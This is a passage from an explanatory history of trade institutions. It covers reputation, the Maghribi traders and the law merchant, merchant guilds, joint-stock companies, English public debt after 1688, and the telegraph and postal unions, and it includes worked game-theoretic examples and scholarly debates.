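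This reasoning holds only if news travels quickly and accurately and agents are easy to replace. A merchant who would lose more by replacing an agent than by tolerating a little theft may forgive the cheat, and an agent who expects forgiveness has less reason to be honest.

### Letters and lawsuits

Nearly all the evidence about the Maghribis comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about these eleventh-century traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and only 26 are court documents.

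In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie used the published documents to argue that the coalition never existed. The Maghribis could sue in Jewish courts, and if that failed they could turn to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Friends who did each other commercial favours often also had a formal partnership that set out what each had invested and how they would divide the profits. Maghribis also formed business associations with outsiders, which would matter in Greif's model because a cheat who can find work outside the group has less to fear from the other members.

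Greif replied that he had asked whether a court could make a distant agent honest, and had never denied that the Maghribis used courts. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), he objected that most of his critics' examples came from settling dead traders' estates, for which legal proceedings were compulsory. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), he counted only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, among all the works his critics cited. One of the four appeared thirteen times in their footnotes.

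The two sides also disagree about Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using Abun as an agent. Edwards and Ogilvie answered that the accusation was made in a court of law, that the reprimand came from only 315 miles away, and that damage to his reputation merely supplemented legal sanctions. Greif replied that the word they read as "court", *majlis*, means any place where people gather. Abun complained in a letter that nobody in the region would go into business with him.

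The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose later work on the Geniza letters both sides cite, concluded that Abun's fellow merchants were ashamed even to be seen reading his letters. Abun eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. His case is good evidence that gossip could ruin a trader. It also shows a weakness in using gossip for enforcement, since the group kept punishing him after he had answered the charge.

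By 2012 the two sides were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some Maghribis belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. According to Greif's page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, they also concluded that there was too little evidence to establish how much the legal system mattered for agents. Greif says courts made misconduct public and helped to define it.

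The small number of lawsuits doesn't settle how much courts mattered, because a court that deters cheating hears few cases, just as a coalition that deters it expels few members. The letters show that reputation mattered a great deal to agents, but not that the group was closed or that its members would have trusted each other as much without courts.

### A judge who only keeps records

Gossip works less well among thousands of merchants from different countries. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) asks how such merchants could trust each other. Its answer was inspired by the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that European merchants supposedly developed themselves and that merchant judges applied.

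The model makes trust as difficult as possible. No two merchants ever meet twice, and nobody can see how a stranger has treated earlier partners. Each deal is a prisoner's dilemma, so without some further institution everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who has no police and cannot seize anything. Each deal goes through six steps:

1. Before trading, each merchant may pay the judge to find out whether his partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
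2. The two merchants trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may complain to the judge at his own expense, but only if he paid for the check in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is true.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment permanently.

Merchants refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or has not paid for the check. Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example shows how this rule keeps merchants honest. In it, two honest merchants each gain 1 from a deal, while a merchant who cheats an honest partner gains 7. The check costs 1/3 and a complaint costs 3. A cheat who pays damages gives up twice what his victim receives, for example because he has to sell property at a bad price. The discount factor is 0.9.

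Suppose the judge awards the victim 3, which costs the cheat 6. If the cheat refuses to pay, nobody will trade with him again. Honest trade would bring him 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in each later round, which is worth 9 × 2/3 = 6 today. He loses as much by refusing as by paying, so he is just willing to pay. The victim is just willing to complain, since the damages cover his costs. A merchant who cheats gains 6 more than he would by being honest but then loses 6 in damages, so he has no reason to cheat. Everyone pays for the check, because a merchant who skips it cannot complain and finds no honest partner.

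More generally, damages must be at least as much as a cheat gained, but no more than his future trade is worth, or he will give up trading rather than pay and the victim will get nothing. They must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. When these conditions hold, nobody cheats and the judge hears no cases, so merchants pay only for the checks.

The judge thus makes reputation effective among strangers at a low cost. A merchant needs only one fact from one place, so he doesn't have to trace his partner's previous partners and decide which of them is telling the truth. The judge's fee also solves a public-good problem, because merchants who check their partners for their own protection help deter cheating against others.

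A corrupt judge could threaten to record a false judgment unless a merchant bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants may still refuse, if they expect that a judge who has received one bribe will keep demanding more. But with the figures above, a small bribe is worth paying. Refusing is worth 6, whereas a merchant who pays can cheat his next partner, ignore the judgment and leave the trade with 6⅔ minus the bribe. Merchants would refuse only if the payoff from cheating were no more than about 6.3 instead of 7. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder still to stop a convicted cheat from bribing the judge to hide his record.

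### Justice at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues applied their model to the fairs of Champagne, a county in what is now north-eastern France. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, and in the thirteenth century they were the centre of international trade in Europe. Merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, so they had many opportunities to cheat. Those who controlled the fairs admitted only merchants in good standing. Milgrom and colleagues regard this as equivalent to the check in their model, although merchants at the fairs did not have to consult a judge before each deal.

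*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. In a column republished by Naked Capitalism (2015), Ogilvie wrote that the fairs had no private judges and that a public court sat throughout each one. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the fairs' success and decline to the policies of public authorities. The French crown took over the county of Champagne in 1285, and by about 1350 the fairs had become regional markets. The dates fit this explanation, though war and plague also disrupted trade in those decades.

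The law merchant may not have existed in the form that economists describe. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some research casts doubt on its existence as a legal code. The legal historian Emily Kadens, a leading critic, argues that customs varied from place to place and that merchants relied more on contracts and local law than on any customs shared across Europe.

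These criticisms undermine the fairs as an example of private justice but do less damage to the model, which works equally well if a prince appoints the judge. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the local lord might do so, and noted that the fairs imprisoned cheats. But a count's officers could seize a merchant or his goods only inside the county. Once he had gone home, he still had a reason to pay if he wanted to return to the fair. The fairs probably combined coercion inside the county with reputation outside it, but the surviving evidence gives no good way to measure how much each contributed.

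The model also suggests why states later took over enforcement. If a court can seize a debtor's property wherever he lives, merchants don't need to check each other before every deal. The savings grow with the number of deals, so public courts became more attractive as trade expanded. On this view, strangers could already trade without states, and states lowered the cost.

### How merchants restrained rulers

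Reputation can also restrain a ruler, whom a merchant cannot sue in the ruler's own court. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribis a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified. They responded by sending their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he removed the extra tariff.

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that such boycotts became harder as trade grew, and that merchant guilds made them dependable. A merchant guild was an association that supervised the merchants of a town or region at home and abroad. In some Italian cities, the government did this instead. Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains the argument in more detail.

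Another invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that *n* merchants visit a city each year and that their trade is worth 200*n* − *n*² in total, which peaks at 10,000 when 100 merchants come. The city taxes trade at 10% and spends half the revenue on protecting merchants, so at that peak it keeps 500 a year. Its discount factor is 0.9, so an income of 1 a year, starting next year, is worth 9 today.

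If the city stops protecting one merchant, it saves 5. If only he stays away afterwards, the other merchants take over nearly all his business, and total trade falls from 10,000 to 9,999. The city loses 0.05 a year in net revenue, worth 0.45 today, so it gains by cheating him. Even if two friends leave with him, the city loses only about 4, which is still less than it saved. But if all hundred merchants leave, it loses 500 a year, worth 4,500 today, which is far more than the 500 it could save by cheating all of them for a year.

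A boycott therefore has to include merchants whom the ruler has treated well. They are tempted to break it because, when few merchants are left, each is valuable to the city, which then has good reason to treat him fairly. In this example, the city could credibly promise protection to as many as 94 merchants, even if each could threaten only to withdraw his own business. A boycott with that many exceptions would cost the city about 16, less than the 20 it could save by cheating four merchants.

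Guilds could stop this by punishing members who broke a boycott. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights at home, so expulsion could cost a merchant much of his income. Genoese officials took the rules seriously. Genoa boycotted Tabriz, a city on the route to the Persian Gulf, after its ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants in 1340. Three years later, Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that road and he had carried no merchandise.

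von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, challenge the claim that guilds needed to punish their own members. Their version of the model requires only that guilds could restrict membership. The historical cases nevertheless show towns and guilds spending a great deal of effort on discipline.

### The Hanseatic League

German merchants had more trouble than Italian ones keeping discipline among themselves, because they came from many small towns. In 1252 those trading in Bruges, the main port of Flanders, obtained privileges from the city and formed a *Kontor*, or trading office. Any German merchant who came to Bruges could join. But the *Kontor* had no power over merchants in their home towns, so it could not stop them from trading with Bruges during a boycott.

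In 1280, most foreign merchants in Bruges, including the Germans, moved their trade to Aardenburg because Bruges had violated its agreements. Bruges negotiated, and they returned two years later. After that, the city respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but continued to mistreat the Germans.

In a different dispute, the German towns learned to discipline each other. In 1284 they stopped sending grain and other food to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Bremen refused to join in, so the other towns excluded its merchants from every *Kontor*. The towns also stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reported a famine so severe that the Norwegians had to make amends. People who had no part in the attack must have gone hungry.

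In 1307 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. Two years later the city agreed to respect their rights, and Flanders' trade grew for the next fifty years. The towns' alliance, which became known as the Hanseatic League, held its first general assembly in 1356 and took control of the Bruges *Kontor*. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges. Cologne refused because any town that broke the boycott faced permanent exclusion. Bruges gave in two years later.

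The years after 1282 are the best evidence for the theory. The same city treated some groups of foreign merchants better than others, in line with how well each group could organise a boycott. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Italians may have been more valuable customers. The growth of trade after a settlement is weaker evidence. Genoa's trade with North Africa roughly doubled after the local ruler guaranteed Genoese merchants' safety in 1161, but the agreement also cut customs duties. Greif considers the cut too small to explain the increase, though a single case cannot rule out other causes.

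### Protection and monopoly

Sheilagh Ogilvie has criticised this account of guilds since 1995. She sees guilds mainly as cartels that kept out competitors and raised prices. Greif asks why powerful rulers would have helped foreign merchants organise if guilds only took money from the rulers. Ogilvie answers that rulers and guilds shared the profits. Rulers granted merchants exclusive privileges in return for taxes and loans, at the expense of customers and excluded traders.

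Greif replies that a cartel raises prices by reducing trade, yet trade grew after rulers recognised the guilds. He also notes that many guilds admitted newcomers who paid a fee. But he accepts that guilds changed. Once the Hanseatic League had secured its members' safety, it used its power to crush other groups of traders, whether or not they were more efficient.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggests. A guild could threaten its members with expulsion because membership was profitable, and it was profitable partly because outsiders could not trade on the same terms. Monopoly at home therefore helped merchants act together abroad. Greif better explains how guilds obtained protection from foreign rulers, while Ogilvie better explains why they kept their privileges once they no longer needed them for protection, and who bore the cost.

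### Liability for a neighbour's debt

Many towns also relied on community responsibility, which made all the merchants of a town liable for each other's debts abroad. If a merchant from one town failed to pay a creditor in another, and his own town did nothing about it, the creditor's town could seize goods from any of the debtor's fellow townsmen.

This gave the debtor's town a reason to make him pay. If he owed 20 and his neighbours had goods worth 200 in the creditor's town, it was cheaper for them to collect 20 from him than to risk a seizure. A creditor could lend without knowing whether the borrower was honest or expecting to see him again, as long as he knew which town the borrower came from and that its merchants wanted to go on trading. Greif, in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*, treats the system as an early foundation of trade between strangers. Edwards and Ogilvie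 reject this account for the Champagne fairs too, because they find that public courts enforced contracts there.

Collective liability could also turn a private quarrel into a conflict between communities. In or shortly before 1241, in Boston, England, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. English merchants then beat the Flemings in the town and stole their goods.

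Greif argues that the growth of trade gradually undermined community responsibility. As towns grew and more strangers traded in them, it became easier for a merchant to lie about where he came from and harder for a town to watch over its own members. Rich merchants had more goods abroad to lose and could often borrow on their own names, so they gained little by guaranteeing their neighbours' debts. Lenders had little reason to choose borrowers carefully if somebody else would pay.

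Rulers who could enforce debts themselves could protect people from having their goods seized for someone else's debt. In 1275 the First Statute of Westminster prohibited towns and fairs in England from seizing the goods of anyone from within the kingdom for a debt that he neither owed nor had guaranteed. The rule was practical because royal courts had power over debtors throughout England. They had no such power abroad, and for centuries rulers continued to authorise merchants to seize the goods of foreign debtors' countrymen.

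## Joint-stock companies and trustworthy public debt, 1600 to 1860

By 1600, European merchants traded regularly with strangers but seldom left money with them for long. A partnership typically funded one voyage or a few years of trade, then sold its goods and divided the proceeds. Trade with Asia required more money for longer. *The Transition to Locked-In Capital in the First Corporations* (Vasu 2017) describes voyages that took years instead of months and needed guns, soldiers, trading posts and ships of up to 1,000 tons, where 100 tons had been enough before. Merchants could not raise this much among themselves, so they sought money from people outside the trade.

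Over the next two and a half centuries, thousands of strangers came to commit money for decades. Some bought shares in joint-stock companies, in which many investors own parts of one common fund. Others lent to governments they trusted to repay.

### The Dutch East India Company

Between 1595 and 1601, Dutch partnerships sent 65 ships to Asia, and 50 returned. Merchants who invested in every Amsterdam expedition earned an average of 27% a year, according to *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010). But the partnerships competed with each other, and the Dutch Republic was at war with Spain. The Estates General, the Republic's highest political body, wanted one company strong enough to trade and fight in Asia. In 1602 the partnerships merged into the Dutch East India Company (VOC, from its Dutch initials), which had a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia. Investors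 subscribed about 6.4 million guilders. The surviving registers list 1,143 subscribers in Amsterdam and 264 in Zeeland.

The charter let shareholders withdraw their money in 1612, once the directors had presented full accounts for the first ten years, so the company's capital was not meant to be permanent. By 1610 the directors expected a rush of withdrawals and asked the Estates General to excuse them from presenting the accounts. The Estates General resisted at first, then agreed because it did not want to weaken the company. Gelderblom and colleagues date this decision to November 1613, though other sources give 1612. The shareholders' money then stayed in the company permanently, in open breach of the charter.

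The breach made long-term investment worthwhile. Suppose a fort costs 100 and saves the company 10 a year for thirty years. Investors who leave after five years have recovered only half the cost, so they will build the fort only if the next investors pay them for its remaining use. If their money stays in for all thirty years, they can expect to recover three times the cost.

Shareholders could not withdraw their money, but they could sell their shares without taking anything out of the company. According to Gelderblom and Jonker's *Completing a Financial Revolution* (2004), these sales created a booming market in Amsterdam, which by 1609 was strong enough to determine the terms of new public debt. Share prices moved with the company's fortunes, falling from 140% of their original value in 1605 to 80% in 1606 after bad news from Asia and a lack of dividends. In 1609 Isaac le Maire, a former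 director, tried to push the price down by selling shares short, and the government responded by banning the practice.

Shareholders also had limited liability, so they could lose no more than they had invested. In an ordinary partnership, a creditor could pursue any partner for the whole debt. Dutch shipowners already had some protection, because they could escape further claims by giving up their share of the ship. The directors' position is less clear. Gelderblom and colleagues find that the charter freed them from personal liability, but an early version of *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues, 2013) dates their general protection to 1623.

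Limited liability protects owners from the company's creditors, while entity shielding protects the company from its owners' creditors. If a VOC shareholder could not pay his baker, the baker could seize his shares but not the company's ships. Without this rule, anyone who lent to the VOC would have had to worry about the private debts of more than a thousand shareholders.

This left shareholders with little control. Only six of the charter's 46 articles dealt with them. Directors sat for life, provincial and city governments filled vacancies, and ordinary shareholders had no vote. The company was supposed to pay a dividend whenever its cash reached 5% of its capital, but paid nothing until 1610. In 1622 angry shareholders pointed out in pamphlets that investors in the English East India Company could elect and dismiss their directors every year.

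### Why the English company took longer

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600. Its investors at first funded one voyage at a time, and later a few at a time, and took their money back afterwards. Historians have usually held that its capital became permanent in 1657, under a charter from Oliver Cromwell.

*The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues, 2017) argues that English investors insisted on committing their money for short terms because they feared the Crown. A monarch could more easily take money from a permanent fund than from one that was returned to its owners every few years. The Dutch Republic had no strong executive, and merchants held much of the power, so a long commitment was safer there. On this view, English investors accepted permanent capital only after the civil war of the 1640s gave Parliament more control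 over the Crown.

The delay put the English at a disadvantage. *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2017) explains that the VOC kept a separate fleet in Asia for defence and regional trade, which reached 100 ships by the end of the century. This left its other ships free to load and sail home. The English had far fewer ships in Asia, so their trading fleets had to stay there longer.

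Vasu doubts that fear of the Crown was the main reason. The Dutch Republic had no king in the 1590s, yet the early Dutch partnerships returned investors' money after each voyage. The English company also began to group voyages in 1613, long before the civil war. Vasu instead emphasises that English investors had less experience of the trade and knew less about whether it would be profitable, which made the right to withdraw more valuable.

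Suppose an investor puts 100 into a trade with two successive voyages, each of which multiplies his money by the same unknown factor, equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.9. If he can withdraw after the first voyage, he ends up with 225 or 90, an average of 157.5. If he cannot, he ends up with 225 or 81, an average of 153. But if permanent capital pays for forts that add 5% to the final result, the average without withdrawal rises to about 161, so he does better to give up the right to withdraw. Now suppose he knows less about the trade, and the factor is equally likely to be 1.8 or 0.6. He averages 192 if he can withdraw and 189 if he cannot, even with the forts, so he keeps the right.

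The date of 1657 is also in doubt. Cromwell's charter is lost, and Jennings (2025), in *Transition to a permanent capital*, points out that the company's 1657 agreement with its investors let them withdraw in 1664. As that date approached, the directors discussed what to do if many investors withdrew. Jennings thinks a new agreement in March 1665 removed the right to withdraw. From 1668, anyone who acquired shares had to swear to abide by that agreement.

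Shareholders could still vote to wind up the company, but each £500 of stock now carried one vote. By 1671 about 38 large investors held around 40% of the votes, and they wanted the company to continue. *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* adds that in 1698 the company lent its entire capital to the Crown, which had the legal right to repay the loan but in practice could not.

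Legal scholars disagree about whether permanent capital needs a special law. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argue that it does, because no company can check what each owner has promised his own creditors. Margaret Blair argues that once a company is a legal entity, its members can lock in the capital through the company's own rules. Jennings's reconstruction of the English case supports Blair.

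The Dutch case fits poorly with the theory that investors needed protection from the state, because the state stopped them from withdrawing their money. Limits on the executive may explain why Dutch investors agreed to commit their money for ten years, but not why it stayed in after that.

### The conquest of the Banda Islands

The VOC's capital also paid for conquest. Nearly all the world's nutmeg and mace came from the Banda Islands, a small group in what is now eastern Indonesia. The company pressed local leaders to sell only to the Dutch, but the islanders went on trading with English and Asian merchants. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded. His forces executed dozens of leaders, enslaved many other people and drove the rest into the hills, where many starved. Historians commonly estimate that the conquest reduced the islands' population from about 15,000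 to about 1,000. The company then divided the land into nutmeg plantations and supplied them with enslaved workers.

The features that helped investors act together also made it hard for any of them to stop a war. Gelderblom and colleagues describe Pieter Lintgens, a large shareholder and a Baptist, who sold his shares because he objected to the VOC's warfare. The sale took no money out of the company. In 1608 a VOC admiral advised his successor not to try to combine business with war, and the directors responded by putting war first.

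The islanders had no shares, no seat in the Estates General and no court that would hear their case against a company with the legal right to wage war. A comparison of Dutch and English profits leaves out their deaths, although the nutmeg monopoly was part of the Dutch advantage.

### Why kings paid more to borrow

Rulers also needed large sums for long periods, mostly to fight wars, but lenders had no reliable way to make a king repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how England's early Stuart kings could dismiss judges who ruled against them and move cases to courts they controlled.

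In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the loan only in 1628. People rarely lent to the Crown by choice, and in 1626 it imprisoned some of those who refused. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

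A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but war can make that reason too weak. Suppose he owes 100 and that access to future loans is worth 15 a year to him, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that access is worth 15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 135 today, which is more than he owes, so he repays. If a war threatens his throne and his discount factor falls to 0.8, it is worth only 15 × (0.8 + 0.8² + ...) = 60, and he defaults.

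Lenders charge for the risk that they won't be repaid. If they can earn 4% elsewhere and see a 9% chance each year of losing everything, they need an interest rate of about 14% to break even. If the chance is 2%, they need about 6%. Before 1688, the English Crown paid between 6% and 30% on small, short-term loans, while Holland could borrow long-term at 4%.

### Parliament and the public debt after 1688

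In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, opponents of James II drove him from the throne, and Parliament offered it to his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband William. Parliament secured sole authority over new taxes and soon gained the right to audit spending. The king also lost the power to dismiss judges at will.

North and Weingast argue that these changes made the government's promise to repay credible. The king could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, where wealthy people, including many potential lenders, were well represented. In return, Parliament voted enough taxes to fund the government, which gave the king less reason to default. He also knew that two kings had lost their thrones within fifty years.

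Parliament began to earmark a new tax for the interest on each long-term loan, and in 1698 it set up a reserve in case any of these taxes fell short. In 1694 it let the subscribers to a £1.2 million loan form a company, the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once, cutting off the government's credit. This made creditors act together, much as guilds had made merchants act together when they boycotted a ruler. The government expected the £1.2 million loan to fill slowly, but subscribers took a third of it on the first day and another third over the next two.

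Parliament itself could have cheated lenders, but North and Weingast think the division of power made this difficult. Only the Crown could propose spending, both houses had to approve it, and independent courts could enforce the government's promises.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national income. By 1720 it was £54 million, about as much as the country produced in a year. Interest rates fell over the same period, as these loans show.

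| Year | Amount borrowed | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

### Did the constitution make credit cheap?

Five years after the revolution, the government still had to pay 14% to borrow. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, by the economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades. Wars and political unrest pushed rates up. They also tended to move with Dutch rates, so their eventual fall was not purely a British achievement. Britain paid at least as much as some European states with weaker protection of property. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that institutional reforms do not quickly lower a government's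 borrowing costs.

The amount borrowed is better evidence for North and Weingast, since lenders supplied nearly seventeen times as much within nine years. But the government also wanted far more money because it was fighting France. The later Stuarts had also been able to borrow. Charles II owed more than £1 million on the loans he stopped repaying in 1672.

The political scientist David Stasavage argues that lenders cared which party was in power. Many government creditors supported the Whigs, while the Tories drew more support from landowners, whose taxes paid the interest. He found that the government borrowed more cheaply under the Whigs and that its credit became secure only after their long rule began in 1715. The constitutional argument has a serious gap here, because a Parliament dominated by taxpayers could have agreed with the king to default. After the settlement of 1688, lenders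 no longer depended on the king's word alone, but they still needed a parliamentary majority that wanted to repay them.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, asks how much of the settlement was new and how much only put earlier changes in order. If many of its rules were already taking hold before 1688, comparing borrowing before and after that year exaggerates the revolution's effect.

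### From the Bubble Act to general incorporation

In 1720 the South Sea Company offered to take over much of the national debt by persuading its holders to exchange it for company shares. The share price rose from under £130 in January to nearly £1,000 in the summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. In June, before the crash, Parliament had passed the Bubble Act, which prohibited businesses from acting as corporations or issuing transferable shares without a charter or an Act of Parliament. The historian Ron Harris argues that the South Sea Company wanted the law to stop new ventures from competing with it for investors' money.

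The Act only partly explains why corporations remained rare. The Globalist's *The World's First Corporations* notes that for two centuries after 1600 almost nobody founded one for manufacturing or for trade within Europe, because most producers could raise enough money from people they knew. Canal promoters obtained their own Acts of Parliament. Other businesses placed their assets with trustees and divided ownership into shares, but each shareholder remained liable for all the debts. Railways, which boomed after 1830, needed far more money and took years to earn any of it back.

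Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825. From 1844, founders could create a corporation by registering it, though its shareholders still had unlimited liability. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 made limited liability available to companies with at least 25 members, and from 1856 any seven people could form a limited company in most lines of business. Anyone who filed the right documents could now obtain a privilege that the founders of the East India companies had negotiated with their rulers.

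Limited liability mattered because it let people invest without needing to know who the other shareholders were. If ten people invest 100 each and the company fails with 2,000 in unpaid debts, unlimited liability makes each of them liable for the debts. If only two of the ten have any money left, creditors can collect 1,000 from each. A rich investor therefore has to know who the other shareholders are and whether any of them has sold out to somebody poorer. Under limited liability, he loses only his 100, whoever they are, and the creditors lose the 2,000. A bank can charge more for this risk when it lends, but somebody the company injures has no chance to negotiate beforehand.

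### Douglas Allen's measurement thesis

For North and Weingast, modern institutions depended on limiting what rulers could do. In *The Institutional Revolution* (2011), the economist Douglas Allen argues instead that these institutions arose because people became better at measuring things. Before about 1800, employers could seldom tell bad work from bad luck. A ship might arrive late because the captain was idle or because there was no wind.

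Suppose that one captain in ten is idle and always late, and that bad weather delays half of the others. Then only 18% of late captains are idle, so an owner who dismisses every late captain will mostly dismiss good ones. If steam power means that weather delays only one in twenty of the others, 69% of late captains are idle, and lateness becomes a fair reason for dismissal.

Allen thinks this problem explains several institutions that now look corrupt or absurd. British army officers bought their commissions, naval captains kept part of the value of the ships they captured, and private owners ran lighthouses for a fee. These arrangements tied people's income or wealth to results when nobody could supervise their work. Aristocrats who served the Crown could lose their estates and social position, like a deposit, if they proved disloyal. Better clocks, standard weights and measures, and steam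 engines then made performance easier to judge, so governments could rely on salaried officials and dismiss those who did badly.

Most of these improvements came too late to explain the VOC or the settlement of 1688, but their timing fits the growth of salaried administration in the nineteenth century. The army kept selling commissions until 1871, which suggests that people who benefited from an old arrangement could preserve it after it had lost its original purpose.

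Langlois (2013), in *The Institutional Approach to Economic History*, places Allen's book among works that explain puzzling institutions by the problems they solved. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, because a clever economist can find a use for almost anything. Langlois replies that these explanations should be tested against better ones. Deirdre McCloskey, for example, argued that medieval peasants farmed scattered strips of land as insurance, since a flood or a patch of poor soil would rarely ruin all of them. Later researchers found that villagers had other forms of insurance, including associations that pooled their risks, which made scattering look less necessary. Allen's thesis needs a similar test, such as whether countries and trades that could measure work accurately earlier also turned to salaried staff earlier.

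## The first international technical agreements, 1850 to 1914

By the middle of the nineteenth century, telegraph lines linked the main cities of Europe, but each state had its own equipment, prices and rules. A message from Paris could reach the German border in minutes, but then had to wait for a clerk to pass it on. At first, governments dealt with such problems by signing treaties with one neighbour at a time. From 1865 they also founded international unions, in which many states shared one set of rules and met regularly to revise it. Most unions had a small permanent office. By 1914 there were more than thirty such unions.

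Telegraph and postal rules were close to a matching problem, since everyone gained from using the same ones and a state that broke them mostly hurt itself. Agreeing on disease control was harder, because quarantine burdened some states far more than others and nobody could be sure that it worked. European states took 16 years to get from their first international telegraph treaty to a general one, and 41 years to get from their first cholera conference to a binding agreement.

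### Telegrams handed across a table

In 1852 France and the Grand Duchy of Baden opened a shared telegraph station in Strasbourg, with one employee from each country. When a telegram arrived from Paris, the French employee copied it onto a form and handed it across the table. His colleague from Baden translated it into German and sent it on, according to *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ITU explains elsewhere that telegraph lines stopped at borders because each country used a different system.

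The earliest treaties set rules for this handover but did not eliminate it. In 1849 Prussia and Austria agreed to build a line between Berlin and Vienna, with a shared station at Oderberg. Government messages went first, railway business second and the public's telegrams last. Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates, so neither state had to accept a lower rank.

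In 1850 Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed the Austro-German Telegraph Union. Its rules covered only international messages, so each member could run its domestic network as it liked. Members agreed on common pricing, let other states join and met regularly to revise the treaty. In 1857 they put the principles, which they did not expect to change, in a convention and the practical details in separate regulations that they could update as the technology improved.

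France, Belgium, Switzerland and Sardinia founded a similar union in 1855, and members of the two groups also signed agreements with each other. By the end of the decade, a telegram could fall under any of three conventions, depending on its route, and the conventions' rules were similar but not quite consistent.

Twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865, after two and a half months of negotiation. According to ITU's *1865 Paris*, the convention provided for standard equipment, uniform operating instructions, and common rules for tariffs and accounts. Members adopted the Morse apparatus for international lines, so that machines in different countries could exchange messages, and kept their accounts in gold francs. In 1868 they agreed to set up a permanent bureau in Bern. Britain was not a founding member, because private companies ran its telegraphs. It joined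 in 1871, after the government had bought the telegraphs.

The new union took most of its design from the Austro-German one. The agreement of 1865 followed fifteen years in which smaller groups of states had tried out the same rules.

### The postal union

International post was just as complicated. La Poste, the French postal service, says that before 1874 the price of sending a letter abroad depended on the countries involved, the letter's weight, the distance and the port it passed through. In 1863 Montgomery Blair, the head of the United States postal service, persuaded governments to send delegates to a conference in Paris, but according to the Universal Postal Union they could not reach an agreement.

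Heinrich von Stephan, a senior postal official in the North German Confederation, then drew up a plan for a union. According to Linn's Stamp News' *Postal Updates*, his main idea was that one postal administration should collect the charge for a letter, instead of every country that handled it. The Swiss government called a conference in Bern, and on 9 October 1874 the delegates signed a treaty.

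The union had 22 founding members, counting Austria and Hungary separately, although France did not sign until May 1875. Bilateral treaties between every pair of members would have required 231 agreements (22 × 21 ÷ 2), whereas the union needed one convention. The saving grew with membership, since a twenty-third country could join that convention instead of negotiating 22 treaties. In practice, the convention replaced fewer than 231 treaties, because many pairs of countries had never signed one and sent their mail through a third country, but it also covered those letters, which had been the most awkward to price.

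The *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union* (text in "The World and Japan" Database) made its members "a single postal territory". The standard rate for a letter of up to 15 grams to any other member was 25 centimes, though each country could charge between 20 and 32, and more for a long sea voyage. Members also guaranteed each other's mail the right of transit, so no country could block letters between its neighbours or charge whatever it liked to carry them.

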